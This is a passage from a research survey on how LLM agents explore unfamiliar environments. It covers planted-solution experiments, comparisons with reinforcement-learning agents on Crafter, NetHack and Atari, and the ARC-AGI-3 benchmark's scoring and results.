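An agent can also miss something in plain view. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in three sets of tasks: Terminal-Bench (command-line jobs), SWE-Bench Verified (real software bugs) and AppWorld (everyday tasks such as managing email). In the first two, the solution was a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, the help text listed a command labelled as returning the complete solution.

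The researchers counted a solution as found if it appeared in the output of one of the agent's commands, and as used if the agent then read it, ran it or called the command. The table shows the share of all runs in which each happened. The third model is Cohere's Command A Reasoning, which the researchers had fine-tuned on tasks like those in Terminal-Bench.

| Benchmark | gpt-oss-120b: found / used | GLM-4.7: found / used | Command A: found / used |
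|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 81% / 37% | 79% / 50% | 80% / 50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 98% / 17% | 53% / 6% | 94% / 15% |
| AppWorld | 98% / 0.5% | 100% / 0.3% | 91% / 6% |

Engländer and colleagues say that the agents lack environmental curiosity, which they define as the ability to recognize and investigate relevant but unexpected observations. This failure lies between failing to look and failing to use what was found, because the agent has seen the file's name but hasn't explored further by opening the file. By contrast, Liu and colleagues attributed gaps in their agents' knowledge to places and objects that the agents never examined.

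The agents don't seem to have avoided the solutions because using them looked like cheating or a trap. A second model read the agents' reasoning after each discovery and found no case where an agent was suspicious of the solution. Agents said they preferred to solve the task independently in at most 5% of the cases where they left a solution unused. On SWE-Bench, the reasoning didn't mention the solution in more than 96% of these cases. Written reasoning can be incomplete, but another result also suggests that the agents weren't deliberately avoiding the solutions. When the researchers put the solution in a file called "README.md", which a programmer would normally open, gpt-oss-120b used it in 37.5% of Terminal-Bench runs, almost the same rate as before.

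The agents could use the solutions when prompted. Asking gpt-oss-120b, when it found a solution, whether anything it had seen might be relevant raised use on Terminal-Bench from 37% to 53%. Telling it directly to run the file raised use to 95%, and the share of tasks solved rose from 56% to 82%.

Several less direct changes also affected how often the agents used the solutions:

- **Reasoning effort:** On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 11% of runs at low effort, 28% at medium and 37% at high. It also found more solutions at higher effort, but the share of found solutions that it used rose as well, from 18% to 46%. On AppWorld, use stayed near zero at every level.
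- **Prompt:** The basic prompt led to use in 23% of Terminal-Bench runs. Adding an instruction to explore first raised this to 29%, and an instruction to investigate every file raised it to 37%. The main Terminal-Bench results therefore come from a prompt that already told the agent to look.
- **Tools:** On SWE-Bench, adding a dedicated file editor to the basic command line reduced use from 17% to 11% in one harness and from 16% to 8% in another. The agents fixed more bugs with the editor, but they examined their surroundings less.
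- **Training:** After training on AppWorld itself, Command A used the solution at least once in ten attempts on 27% of AppWorld tasks. After training on a broader set of command-line tasks, it did so on 42%.

Changing the temperature made almost no difference. The researchers suspect that training is the underlying cause. In the expert runs that models learn from, the output of each command usually fits the plan, so a model may learn to look for what it asked for and ignore the rest. Three attempts to train this habit away, including one that removed files mid-task and later restored them, did not increase use.

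The agents overlooked the planted solutions, which did not contradict their beliefs. This differs from rejecting evidence, which Qwen3-32B did when it relied on the misleading labels in Austin and colleagues' bandit task.

### What reasoning models still get wrong

The newest experiment suggests that recent models overreact to evidence they chose to gather. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five frontier models, including GPT-5.4, plan laboratory experiments (*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*). In each round, a model saw the results so far and proposed the next batch of candidates, such as protein variants or reaction conditions. The researchers looked up the outcomes in seven existing datasets and estimated the models' beliefs from their written reasoning and the candidates they chose.

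The models changed their beliefs too much after new results, most of all in the first round, even when the prompt gave the full chemical names. Clinging to their earlier beliefs would have had the opposite effect. They still had some fixed preferences; for example, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 consistently avoided the ligand (a molecule that attaches to a metal catalyst) that worked best in one dataset. These results are compatible with those from the planted solutions, because a model could give too much weight to the results of its own experiments and still overlook something it never investigated.

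The models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning records, but they mostly picked candidates similar to those already in the prompt. Models using reasoning stayed even closer to past candidates than models without it. The strength of a model's stated intention to explore did not correlate with how rare or new its choices were. A tool that supplied uncertainty estimates helped only partly, while removing the history from the prompt restored exploration. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models try to explore but can't reason well beyond the examples in the prompt. This differs from the knowing-doing gap in Gemma, which identified the right untried arm but didn't choose it.

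Some of these explanations apply less well to reasoning models than others do. The timing explanation applies at most to models that answer quickly, since o1 used empowerment more than people did. Misreading the evidence or giving too much weight to the first results also matters less when a model reasons at length. Simple copying had largely disappeared in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, although the tendency to stay close to past candidates may be a subtler form of it. Agents still make poor choices about what to test in both the button game and the laboratory experiments. More reasoning made agents more likely to follow up unexpected findings on Terminal-Bench, but general ability doesn't guarantee that they will. GLM-4.7 solved 62% of the AppWorld tasks that contained a planted solution, but called the solution command in only 0.3% of runs.

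## LLM agents compared with reinforcement-learning agents

Besides people and bandit algorithms, researchers compare LLM agents with reinforcement-learning (RL) agents such as PPO, DQN and Dreamer, which learns a model of its environment and trains inside that model. An RL agent normally starts with random weights. It has to learn that keys open doors, and even which action moves it left, by acting in the test environment for thousands to billions of steps. An LLM agent has already learned about keys and doors from text, and it acts in the environment for between one episode and a few dozen. The comparison therefore measures how much of the RL agent's experience can be replaced by general knowledge.

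### Why RL agents need so many steps

DQN usually explores with epsilon-greedy, and PPO draws each action from its policy's probabilities. When rewards are sparse, random exploration seldom finds them, so designers add an exploration bonus. A bonus based on visit counts is of little use in large environments, where states rarely repeat exactly, but one based on prediction error still works. Random network distillation (RND) computes this error with two networks. The first has random weights that never change, and the second learns to predict the first one's output for the states that the agent visits. Designers add the error to the reward because it is large for unfamiliar states and shrinks as they become familiar. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) applies the same bonus to language models during RL, using the model's internal activity as the input.

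Either bonus measures only how unfamiliar a state is, and the agent receives it only after reaching that state. A new patch of grass can earn as much as the first piece of iron, so the agent spends steps on both. Each update also changes the weights only slightly, so the agent has to repeat a useful sequence of actions many times before its policy produces it reliably.

Dense rewards, which guide an agent during a task, can replace much of this search because their designer has already done part of the exploring. In *Agentick*, Berseth (2026) trained PPO on 37 kinds of grid-world task, with 500,000 steps for each task at each of four difficulty levels. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a program written to solve the task, PPO scored 0.226 with dense rewards and 0.074 with a reward only at the end.

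### Crafter: a manual against a million steps

*SPRING* (Wu, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2023) is still the clearest comparison of learning by reading with learning by practice, though the models it used are now outdated. It tested GPT-4 on Crafter, a simplified, two-dimensional relative of Minecraft in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and tries to survive. The game has 22 achievements, many of which depend on earlier ones. GPT-4 had no training in the game but was given the text of the academic paper that introduced it. A program described each screen in words, listing nearby objects, the player's health and the inventory. At every step, GPT-4 read the last two descriptions and answered nine questions, starting with what was nearby and ending with which action was best.

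| Agent | Training steps | Score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | n/a | 50.5% | 14.3 |
| SPRING with GPT-4 | 0 | 27.3% | 12.3 |
| DreamerV3 | 1 million | 14.5% | 11.7 |
| PPO | 1 million | 4.6% | 4.2 |
| Rainbow (an improved DQN) | 1 million | 4.3% | 5.0 |
| Plan2Explore (seeks novelty) | 1 million | 2.1% | 2.1 |
| RND (seeks novelty) | 1 million | 2.0% | 0.7 |
| Random actions | 0 | 1.6% | 2.1 |

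SPRING's lead over DreamerV3 is large by score and small by reward. The reward is one point per achievement in an episode, plus or minus a little for changes in health. The score is closer to a geometric mean of the success rates, so it is higher when successes are spread across more achievements. With two achievements, an agent that always gets one and never the other would score about 9%, while an agent that gets each half the time would score 50%, though both would earn the same reward. SPRING had only five runs, and its reward advantage of 0.6 is well within the variation between runs.

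SPRING's performance depended heavily on the paper it used as a manual and on the questions in its prompts. Without the paper, its reward fell to 0.5, below random play. With the paper but only the final question, it was 2.4. GPT-3.5 reached only 3.3 with the same paper and questions as GPT-4.

SPRING also explored very little beyond what it had read. It never placed a stone, an achievement that random play reaches easily, because the paper it read doesn't present placing stones as useful. But it did experiment when its instructions failed. When Wu and colleagues deleted the line stating that a wooden pickaxe requires a nearby crafting table, the agent failed to make the pickaxe, made other attempts and eventually worked out the missing requirement. It ended with a reward of 9.4.

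### BALROG and NetHack

*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) tested LLMs on six games that researchers had built or adapted for RL. The models received the rules, a list of actions, a text description of what the player could see and the last 16 observations. According to The Decoder, GPT-4o scored 78% on BabyAI (a set of simple navigation tasks), 33% on Crafter and just over 40% on the text game TextWorld. A simple RL algorithm would easily solve BabyAI, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), so an agent that learned through practice would do better on that game than GPT-4o did with its existing knowledge. In a TextWorld task that required finding a coin in a house, agents often returned to rooms they had already searched and missed others entirely.

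Crafter scores have since risen to 57.3% for Gemini 3 Pro and 49.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, according to leaderboard results listed in *AutoMem* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). BALROG's score is the plain share of achievements unlocked per episode, so 57.3% is between 12 and 13 of the 22 achievements. DreamerV3's reward of 11.7 after a million steps implies roughly 12. By this rough conversion, a recent LLM with the rules in its prompt does about as well in its first game as a strong RL agent after a million steps.

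NetHack is much harder. The player descends through more than 50 levels of a dungeon that is different in every game, death is permanent, and a successful game can take 100,000 steps. BALROG measures progress by the deepest dungeon level and the highest experience level the player reaches. It converts these into the share of human games that went on to win from that point. The best model of 2024, o1-preview, averaged 1.57%. Models often died from eating rotten food, though they described it as dangerous when asked.

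On the later leaderboard, Gemini 3 Pro averages 6.8% on NetHack, from five games with widely varying results. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best single game on that leaderboard reached 20.6%, with GPT-6 Astra. The paper's own agent, which used GPT-5.6 and could search a full log of its actions, reached 25.7% in its best first game. Both of these scores are the best of several games, so they are weak evidence of typical performance.

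BALROG has no RL agents in its tables, and the RL literature often uses different measures. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) notes that an agent can raise its NetHack score indefinitely by staying on the first level and killing weak monsters, so it rewards agents for uncovering the map instead. It also says that NetHack requires billions of training steps. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025) left out earlier hierarchical RL methods because they would have taken too long to process that much experience. Paglieri and colleagues wrote in 2024 that even specialized networks trained on billions of data points from the game made very limited progress. Neither kind of agent comes close to finishing NetHack, so the comparison has no winner yet.

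The actions available to an agent matter as much as the choice of model. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) ran 14 LLMs on NetHack, once with single commands such as "move north" and once with 78 human-written programs such as "explore" and "fight", which did part of the exploring for the model. Average progress was 0.69% with the single commands and 1.98% with the programs. GPT-5 reached the fourth level in 84% of games with the programs and 3% without them.

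### Atari and grid worlds

*Exploration with Foundation Models* (Sasso, Conserva and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with Rainbow on seven sparse-reward Atari games. GPT-4o received four recent frames and a list of actions, but no manual or training. The table shows total reward.

| Game | GPT-4o | Rainbow, 250,000 steps | Rainbow, 2.5 million | Rainbow, 25 million | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
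| Freeway | 21 | 8 | 32 | 32 | 29.6 |
| Gravitar | 500 | 64 | 199 | 2,405 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 | 50 | 544 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall | −158 | −26 | −7 | −7 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | −1,000 | 503 | 125 | 1,573 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 600 | 681 | 1,137 | 2,093 | 12,326 |
| Venture | 0 | 8 | 20 | 1,513 | 1,188 |

GPT-4o beat the least-trained Rainbow agent on two games but lost to the most-trained one on all seven. Poor exploration explains only part of this gap. In Montezuma's Revenge, GPT-4o correctly identified the key as its goal but couldn't time the movements needed to reach it. Poor control also limits exploration, because an agent learns little from choosing to try a jump it can't carry out.

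Grid worlds do not require well-timed actions. Sasso and colleagues tested LLMs (GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and older models) on a 5 × 5 grid. The models moved almost straight to a visible goal, but when the goal was hidden and changed position between episodes, they kept returning to squares they had already searched, even when instructed to use their record of past positions. A version of PPO with memory was slow at first but eventually solved the task.

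*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) found a similar weakness in LLMs that choose each move directly. It did not find this weakness in Pinductor, an agent in which the LLM writes a program that models the environment and a planner then picks the moves. The table shows the share of episodes won on grids where the agent sees only part of the map.

| Agent | Episodes of interaction | Empty | Corners | Lava | Unlock | Four rooms |
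|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM choosing each move | 3 | 97% | 23% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Pinductor | 3 | 100% | 83% | 83% | 53% | 80% |
| PPO with memory | 1,000 | 100% | 67% | 15% | 40% | 0% |

A thousand episodes is little training for PPO, which might well have overtaken Pinductor with more. Still, an LLM needed only three episodes to beat PPO when it was used to describe the environment rather than act in it.

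In *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill, 2026), the LLM doesn't choose moves either. Gemini 3 Pro read code defining the states, actions and reward, but not how actions change the state. It wrote ten candidate policies per round as Python programs and revised them after seeing how the best one did. This method, PromptPO, matched or beat the best of several RL algorithms in 15 of 19 environments, and in 11 it needed less than a tenth of the steps. RL did better on simulated robots that required direct control of the force at each joint. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill attribute PromptPO's exploration to generating and testing many policies per round, so much of it came from the loop around the LLM.

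On Berseth's grid tasks, PPO trained for 2 million steps per task and level, while GPT-5 mini had no training on the tasks and saw only the current state, with no memory of earlier ones. PPO succeeded more often on easy levels (61% against 49%), but GPT-5 mini did better on medium (33% against 28%), hard (22% against 16%) and expert levels (19% against 10%). Overall, PPO scored 0.287 and GPT-5 mini scored 0.309 on the scale from random play to the reference program.

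### What a fair comparison requires

These experiments differ in so many ways that a single winning score means little. One easily overlooked difference is tuning. *GVGAI-LLM* (2025) left its PPO and DQN agents at fixed settings, on the grounds that the LLMs had no preparation either. This treats both sides alike but may understate what RL can do, because RL results depend heavily on such settings. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill instead compared their method with whichever RL algorithm did best in each environment.

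| Condition | How the two sides differ | What a fair comparison does |
|---|---|---|
| Environment steps | SPRING had none in training, and its RL rivals had a million | Plots both scores against steps, instead of picking one budget |
| Prior knowledge | SPRING read a manual; Berseth's PPO had rewards that guided it toward the goal | Lists what people supplied to each side, including the reward |
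| Form of observation | GPT-5 mini read a grid of text symbols, and PPO saw small gray images | Gives both the same information, or tests several formats |
| Actions | In Cupiał and colleagues' tests, ready-made programs nearly tripled progress | Gives both the same set of actions |
| Compute | RL trains separately for each task; an LLM's pre-training serves all of them | Reports training and running compute separately |
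| Cost | An LLM agent pays for every step, and a trained RL agent runs almost free | Gives the total cost for a stated number of episodes |
| Number of attempts | Fox and colleagues report the best of several games as well as averages | Reports averages, and whether the map or memory carries over |
| Tuning | *GVGAI-LLM* left RL settings untuned; SPRING's authors wrote nine questions for one game | Spends similar effort on both sides |

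None of the comparisons here meets all these conditions. Berseth comes closest on tasks and scoring, but says the agents did not have matching compute, supervision or observations. Pre-training is especially hard to account for. Counting all of it toward one game would be unreasonable, but leaving it out ignores the compute and data that gave the LLM its knowledge.

### The objection that LLMs have read about the games

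An RL agent learns by trial that trees provide wood, while an LLM has already read thousands of pages about games where they do. In *Mars* (2024), GPT-4 correctly answered 81% of 72 multiple-choice questions about the game Crafter. *SPRING* had described Crafter as new to GPT-4, on the grounds that the model's training data ended before the game's release. The score doesn't contradict this, since anyone who knows Minecraft could guess many of the answers. Leaked detail is a clearer problem. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill found PromptPO reproducing a maze layout from public documentation, so they replaced the maze with one of their own.

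BALROG's games generate a new map for each episode, so an agent can't memorize the map, but it can still memorize the rules. Even a manual may leave something to discover. *SmartPlay* (2023) notes that the text from the Crafter paper doesn't say how much wood is needed for a crafting table or how much stone for a furnace.

Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill reply that the imbalance is the point of the comparison. They want to know how far pre-training can replace experience, and they say that someone with a control problem can use whichever method works. This is a good answer for anyone choosing between the two, but a weaker one for judging whether LLMs explore well, because an agent that already knows the rules has less to explore. The knowledge SPRING started with led to both its high score and its failure ever to place a stone.

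Environments with unfamiliar rules separate the two questions better. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill generated five random grid worlds in which the policy could see the board but had to estimate the effects of its actions. PromptPO matched the RL algorithms there, though neither PromptPO nor the RL algorithms solved two of the worlds. PromptPO's policies used standard route-planning algorithms, so it still drew on prior knowledge of methods, though not of the particular game. *Mars* changes Crafter's rules so that they contradict common sense. In one type of altered world, adding the ordinary game's rules to the prompt made an LLM agent do worse. The ARC-AGI-3 games give the player no instructions.

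### Who wins at few steps and at many

When agents get only a few episodes, an LLM agent usually outperforms an RL agent trained from scratch if text can describe the environment and general knowledge applies to it. The RL agent has barely begun to learn by then. The LLM agent loses this advantage where success depends on precise timing or force, as in most of the Atari games and on the simulated robots.

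With many training steps, RL agents usually outperform LLM agents if the task stays the same, the simulator takes little compute to run and rewards are frequent enough to learn from. The number of steps needed varies widely. Rainbow overtook GPT-4o between 250,000 and 2.5 million steps on Freeway, and between 2.5 and 25 million on Gravitar. More steps don't always help, however. In the runs where Berseth could follow PPO's progress, PPO's success rate rose by 8.6 percentage points between 500,000 and 1 million steps, but by only 1.6 between 1.5 and 2 million. On the harder levels, PPO was still behind GPT-5 mini when training ended, and the curve gives little reason to expect that another million steps would have changed that.

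LLM agents have rarely been compared with reinforcement-learning agents over many steps because each LLM step is expensive. SPRING made nine calls to GPT-4 per step at about $0.06 per call, so a million steps would have cost about $540,000. Prices have since fallen, but Cupiał and colleagues still estimated an average of $4.35 per NetHack game when the model chose every command.

It is also unclear whether LLM agents would make good use of more attempts. Epoch AI, a research group, had Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 play the card game Earthborne Rangers up to 30 times in a row. The models had the rulebook and could take notes. Only the last fifth of the games counted, so they were free to experiment in the earlier ones. Their scores did not improve and stayed far below an expert's 20 out of 21. In a small dungeon game from *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), by contrast, Claude Opus 5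 reached the reference score in every trial, after 2.3 episodes on average, while the best human player needed five. The dungeon was the same each time, so remembering a good route was enough, and *Learn2Play Bench* cautions that an agent can escape with the treasure without discovering all of the dungeon.

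## Games without instructions: the ARC-AGI-3 results

Most games used to compare LLM agents with RL agents came with rules, a manual or years of online discussion, which gave LLMs a head start. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games designed to remove this advantage. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) describes the benchmark as a test of whether an agent can figure out how an unfamiliar environment works by acting in it, and how many actions it needs to do so. The foundation released the games in March 2026, after a small preview in summer 2025.

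### What the player sees

The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells, each in one of 16 colors, and a list of the allowed actions. A game has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. Nothing happens between the player's turns, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the shapes stand for, or what counts as winning. An LLM's prompt states only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how its reply will be used.

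Each game has several levels that build on one another. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes this progression in ls20, a preview game in which the player moves around a map with the arrow keys. On the first level, the player has to find an object that changes a symbol's shape and use it until the symbol opens the exit. The second level adds items that refill a limited supply of steps, the third makes the symbol's color matter, and on the eighth the player sees only part of the map. An agent that has mastered one level therefore still has to notice that the next one contains something it hasn't tested.

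The designers kept letters, numbers, recognizable pictures and conventions such as green for "go" out of the games. Players can still rely on basic ideas about objects, symmetry, gravity and creatures that pursue goals. The designers also checked that players couldn't win by luck alone. Random play may occasionally solve the first level of each game, which is an easy tutorial, but a million random moves should not get through any later level.

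Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation considered a game only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. When the foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people did this for each game. A typical person might not finish them all.

### How the score works

The score for a level compares the agent's number of actions with a human baseline, which is roughly the median for the first-time players who finished that level:

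level score = min(1.15, h / a)²

Here h is the human baseline and a is the agent's number of actions. If the baseline is 10 actions and the agent takes 20, the ratio is 0.5 and the agent scores 25% for the level. If it takes 100 actions, it scores 1%, and an unfinished level scores 0. Only actions in the game count, so an agent can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. When the foundation tests commercial models, it stops them on any level where they reach five times the human baseline. This cutoff makes little difference to the score, because finishing later would earn less than 4% for the level.

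Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the game's score, the second for 2/15, and so on up to 5/15. (The foundation uses five levels in its formula, although its design rules require at least six.) An agent that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. If it takes twice as many actions on those three levels, it scores 10%. A game's score can't exceed the combined weight of the levels the agent finished, so speed on early levels doesn't make up for missing later ones. The total score is the average over all games.

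The foundation's formula and its explanation differ on how the 1.15 cap applies. The formula applies the cap before squaring, so a level can score up to 1.15², or about 132%, but the explanation gives the maximum as 115%. The difference affects only agents that use fewer actions than people on at least one level. Under either version, an agent can score 100% for a game without matching people on every level. If it reaches the cap on the first four of five levels, it can take 1.68 times the human number of actions on the last level with the 132% maximum, or 1.20 times with the 115% maximum, and still score 100%.

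The count includes the actions an agent takes to learn the rules as well as those it takes to carry out a plan. The human baseline includes both too, so an agent isn't penalized for exploring as much as a first-time player. Beyond that, doubling the number of actions cuts the level's score by three quarters, so a high score requires exploring efficiently rather than thoroughly.

### Four sets of games

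ARC-AGI-3 scores come from four sets of games, and a score on one set is not comparable with a score on another.

| Set | Games | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Preview, 2025 | 3 public and 3 private | A trial competition with an earlier scoring method |
| Public demonstration | 25 | Anyone can play them or build agents for them |
| Semi-private | 55 | Official scores of commercial models |
| Fully private | 55 | The 2026 competition |

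The public games are easier, and the private ones deliberately use different mechanics. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private ones. Developers can also prepare an agent for games they have seen. The foundation published a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an LLM agent that also scored 100% on these games, but the foundation never counts public-set results as official scores.

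### The small network that won the preview

The preview competition ran from July 18 to August 19, 2025, and ranked agents by how many levels they completed on three private games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) gives the results, including an efficiency score. No LLM agent finished in the top three.

| Agent | How it chose actions | Levels | Score | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Small network that learned during play | 18 | 12.58% | 255,964 |
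| Blind Squirrel | Map of game states and a small network | 13 | 6.71% | 109,108 |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Map of game states, no learning | 12 | 3.64% | 278,158 |
| Fluxonian | GPT-4.1 writing code | 5 | 8.04% | 11,890 |
| Play Zero Agent | LLM combined with random moves | 5 | 4.37% | 7,226 |

StochasticGoose, an agent from the research company Tufa Labs, used a convolutional network, a type of neural network designed for images. The network had only four layers and predicted from the current picture which actions would change it. The agent favored those actions and kept learning from the results. In vc33, a public game controlled by clicking, StochasticGoose made nearly 350 clicks with no effect before it learned where clicking worked.

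Learning from whether the picture changes is a simple way around sparse rewards. It gives the network feedback after every action, while the game gives a signal only when a level ends. The network learned nothing about the goal, since a change isn't necessarily useful. But a game with clicks offers 4,096 possible cells, and most clicks do nothing, so an agent that avoids those clicks has far fewer actions to search through.

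Blind Squirrel recorded each picture it reached as a state and each action as a link between two states. It dropped actions that changed nothing or led back in a loop. Whenever it completed a level, it worked out how far each recorded state was from the end and trained a small network on those distances to rank its next moves.

The third agent came from Rudakov and his colleagues and involved no training at all. It divided each picture into patches of a single color and ranked them in five groups, according to how much their size, shape and color made them look like buttons. It then followed three rules:

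1. If the current state has an untested action in the top group, try one at random.
2. If not, take the shortest known path to a state that does.
3. If no such state is within reach, include the next group and start again.

The agent explored systematically because it always kept track of which actions it had tested and how to reach the ones it hadn't. The LLM agents on Park and colleagues' grid map often lost track of this information. A bug made the competition version repeatedly return to the same reset action. In later runs without the bug, the agent solved a median of 16 levels on the private games and 14 on the public ones, or 30 of 52 in total. It failed where there were too many states to search, and it relies on an action always having the same result in the same state.

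Rudakov and colleagues also compared their graph search method with the GPT-4.1 agent, which took only about 4,000 actions per game because it had to wait for the model at every step. With the same limit, graph search solved 10 levels on the private games, random play solved 6, and the GPT-4.1 agent solved 5. The GPT-4.1 result comes from a single run, so its one-level gap with random play means little, though it trailed graph search by five levels.

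The GPT-4.1 agent completed fewer than half as many levels as graph search, but its efficiency score was more than twice as high. It must therefore have used far fewer actions on the levels it did finish.

ARC Prize concluded that some preview games were too easy to solve by brute force, and the 2026 scoring gives that approach almost no credit. A person can finish the first level of vc33 in fewer than five actions. An agent that used 350 clicks would score at most (5/350)², or 0.02%, on that level.

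### From 0.5% to about 80%

ARC Prize now runs models in two setups for official scores. In the standard setup, according to the *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Scores reach 100% in setups that also preserve the model's reasoning between moves. The table shows scores from the standard setup on the semi-private games.

| 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
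| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Between July and September | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% or 81.2% |

The March figure was the highest of the four scores at launch, and the other three were between 0.1% and 0.4%. The May figure comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the Opus 5 figure from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Fable 5.2 leads the standard setup with either of its two reported scores. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gave 79% in November, in "Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka", while *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives 81.2%.

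GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions when it reasoned more, so reasoning partly replaced trial and error. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's score on the standard setup rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. The cost of the test fell from about $48,000 to $26,000, because a game that ends sooner requires fewer calls to the model.

ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This is consistent with the setup with preserved reasoning, where Astra scored 99.9%. It can't describe all levels on the standard setup, because an agent that fast would score far above the 62.7% Astra got there. With preserved reasoning, at least, an LLM agent learns these games in fewer moves than a typical first-time player who finishes them. The benchmark doesn't count thinking, so the agent can consider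 each move for much longer than a person would.

The models may have improved mainly by learning more from each move. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections. It also reports that the ARC Prize team attributed the model's lead to stronger logical reasoning, which let it explore and plan more independently. Astra wrote down the rules of each game as logical statements, in a shorthand it had invented. An agent that can infer a rule from one move needs fewer moves to explore. Better inference would also match the results from the button game of Guiomar and colleagues, where reasoning mainly improved inference. A single move also reveals more in these games than in a noisy bandit, at least if the new games are as predictable as the preview ones.

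Training on similar games is another possible explanation. The official leaderboard is meant for systems that nobody has prepared specifically for ARC-AGI-3, but the foundation can't inspect how companies train their models. It believes that leading models' training data already covered the two earlier ARC benchmarks, which used static puzzles. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 used the puzzles' number-to-color code in its reasoning, though the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. A company could generate thousands of games in the style of ARC-AGI-3 and train on those, so that its model knew the genre even though the private games were new to it. The scores therefore show that current models can explore games they have never seen, but not how well they would do in an environment unlike anything in their training.

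### The offline competition

The 2026 competition used the fully private games and required agents to run offline on limited hardware, which ruled out the large commercial models. ARC Prize released the results on December 4. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, ahead of Fields Model. No one won the $700,000 grand prize, which requires a score of 100% according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*.

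Tufa Labs had also built StochasticGoose, but by June 2026 it had switched to an LLM. Its LLM agent, The Duck, won the competition's first milestone prize. The Duck used Qwen 3.6 27B, a small open model, which studied the grid and acted by writing and running Python code. According to ARC Prize, the team found that its hand-built tools made the model play worse, and that its gains came from better models and from showing the model the board as an image.

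The agents in second and third place in June also relied on an LLM, which received pictures of the board and chose the next actions. The runner-up kept part of the StochasticGoose idea. If clicking on one type of object never changed anything, a fixed rule stopped the agent from clicking on that type for the rest of the level. The third-place agent could generate several candidate actions and choose between them, but its best run had this feature switched off.

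*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a later system that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, using a single graphics card for nine hours. The LLM guesses at the rules, tests each guess with a short batch of actions, and records confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files. The system has no separately trained policy for exploring. Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices rather than to any one component.

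These results are close to GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%, but they come from different games and from agents built for this benchmark. One of Frieder's submissions, for example, switched after six hours to weights trained with further RL. The competition measures how well a small model can do with preparation, whereas the official scores are meant to measure how a general model does without any.

### How people and models explore the same games

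Scores and action counts don't reveal why a player made a move. Pushing the same block three times might be an experiment, part of a plan or a mistake. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) had people think aloud while playing the 25 public games. They compared 144 completed games from 64 paid participants with 119 completed games by LLM agents whose reasoning was recorded. These agents had harnesses built for the benchmark, so they don't represent the standard setup.

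The LLM agents acted to gain information about as often as people did. Among people's actions, 9.1% served only to gain information and another 28.4% served both to gain information and to pursue a goal. For the agents, the figures were 11.9% and 30.5%. The table divides these actions by what prompted them.

| Reason for seeking information | People | LLM agents |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring something unfamiliar without a hypothesis | 40.6% | 10.7% |
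| Testing a hypothesis | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| Investigating an unexpected result | 9.8% | 4.8% |
| More than one of these | 0.1% | 35.5% |

People were much more likely than LLM agents to try something just to see what it did. One player said they didn't know what some purple objects were and clicked on them. LLM agents usually had a guess first. When they hadn't worked out a level's goal, they still named at least one possible goal on 79 of 83 occasions, compared with 36 of 57 for people. Part of the difference in the table may come from the labelling, since more than a third of the models' actions fell into the mixed group. GPT-5.6 Sol assigned the labels, and one of the researchers checked 30 of them and found no errors.

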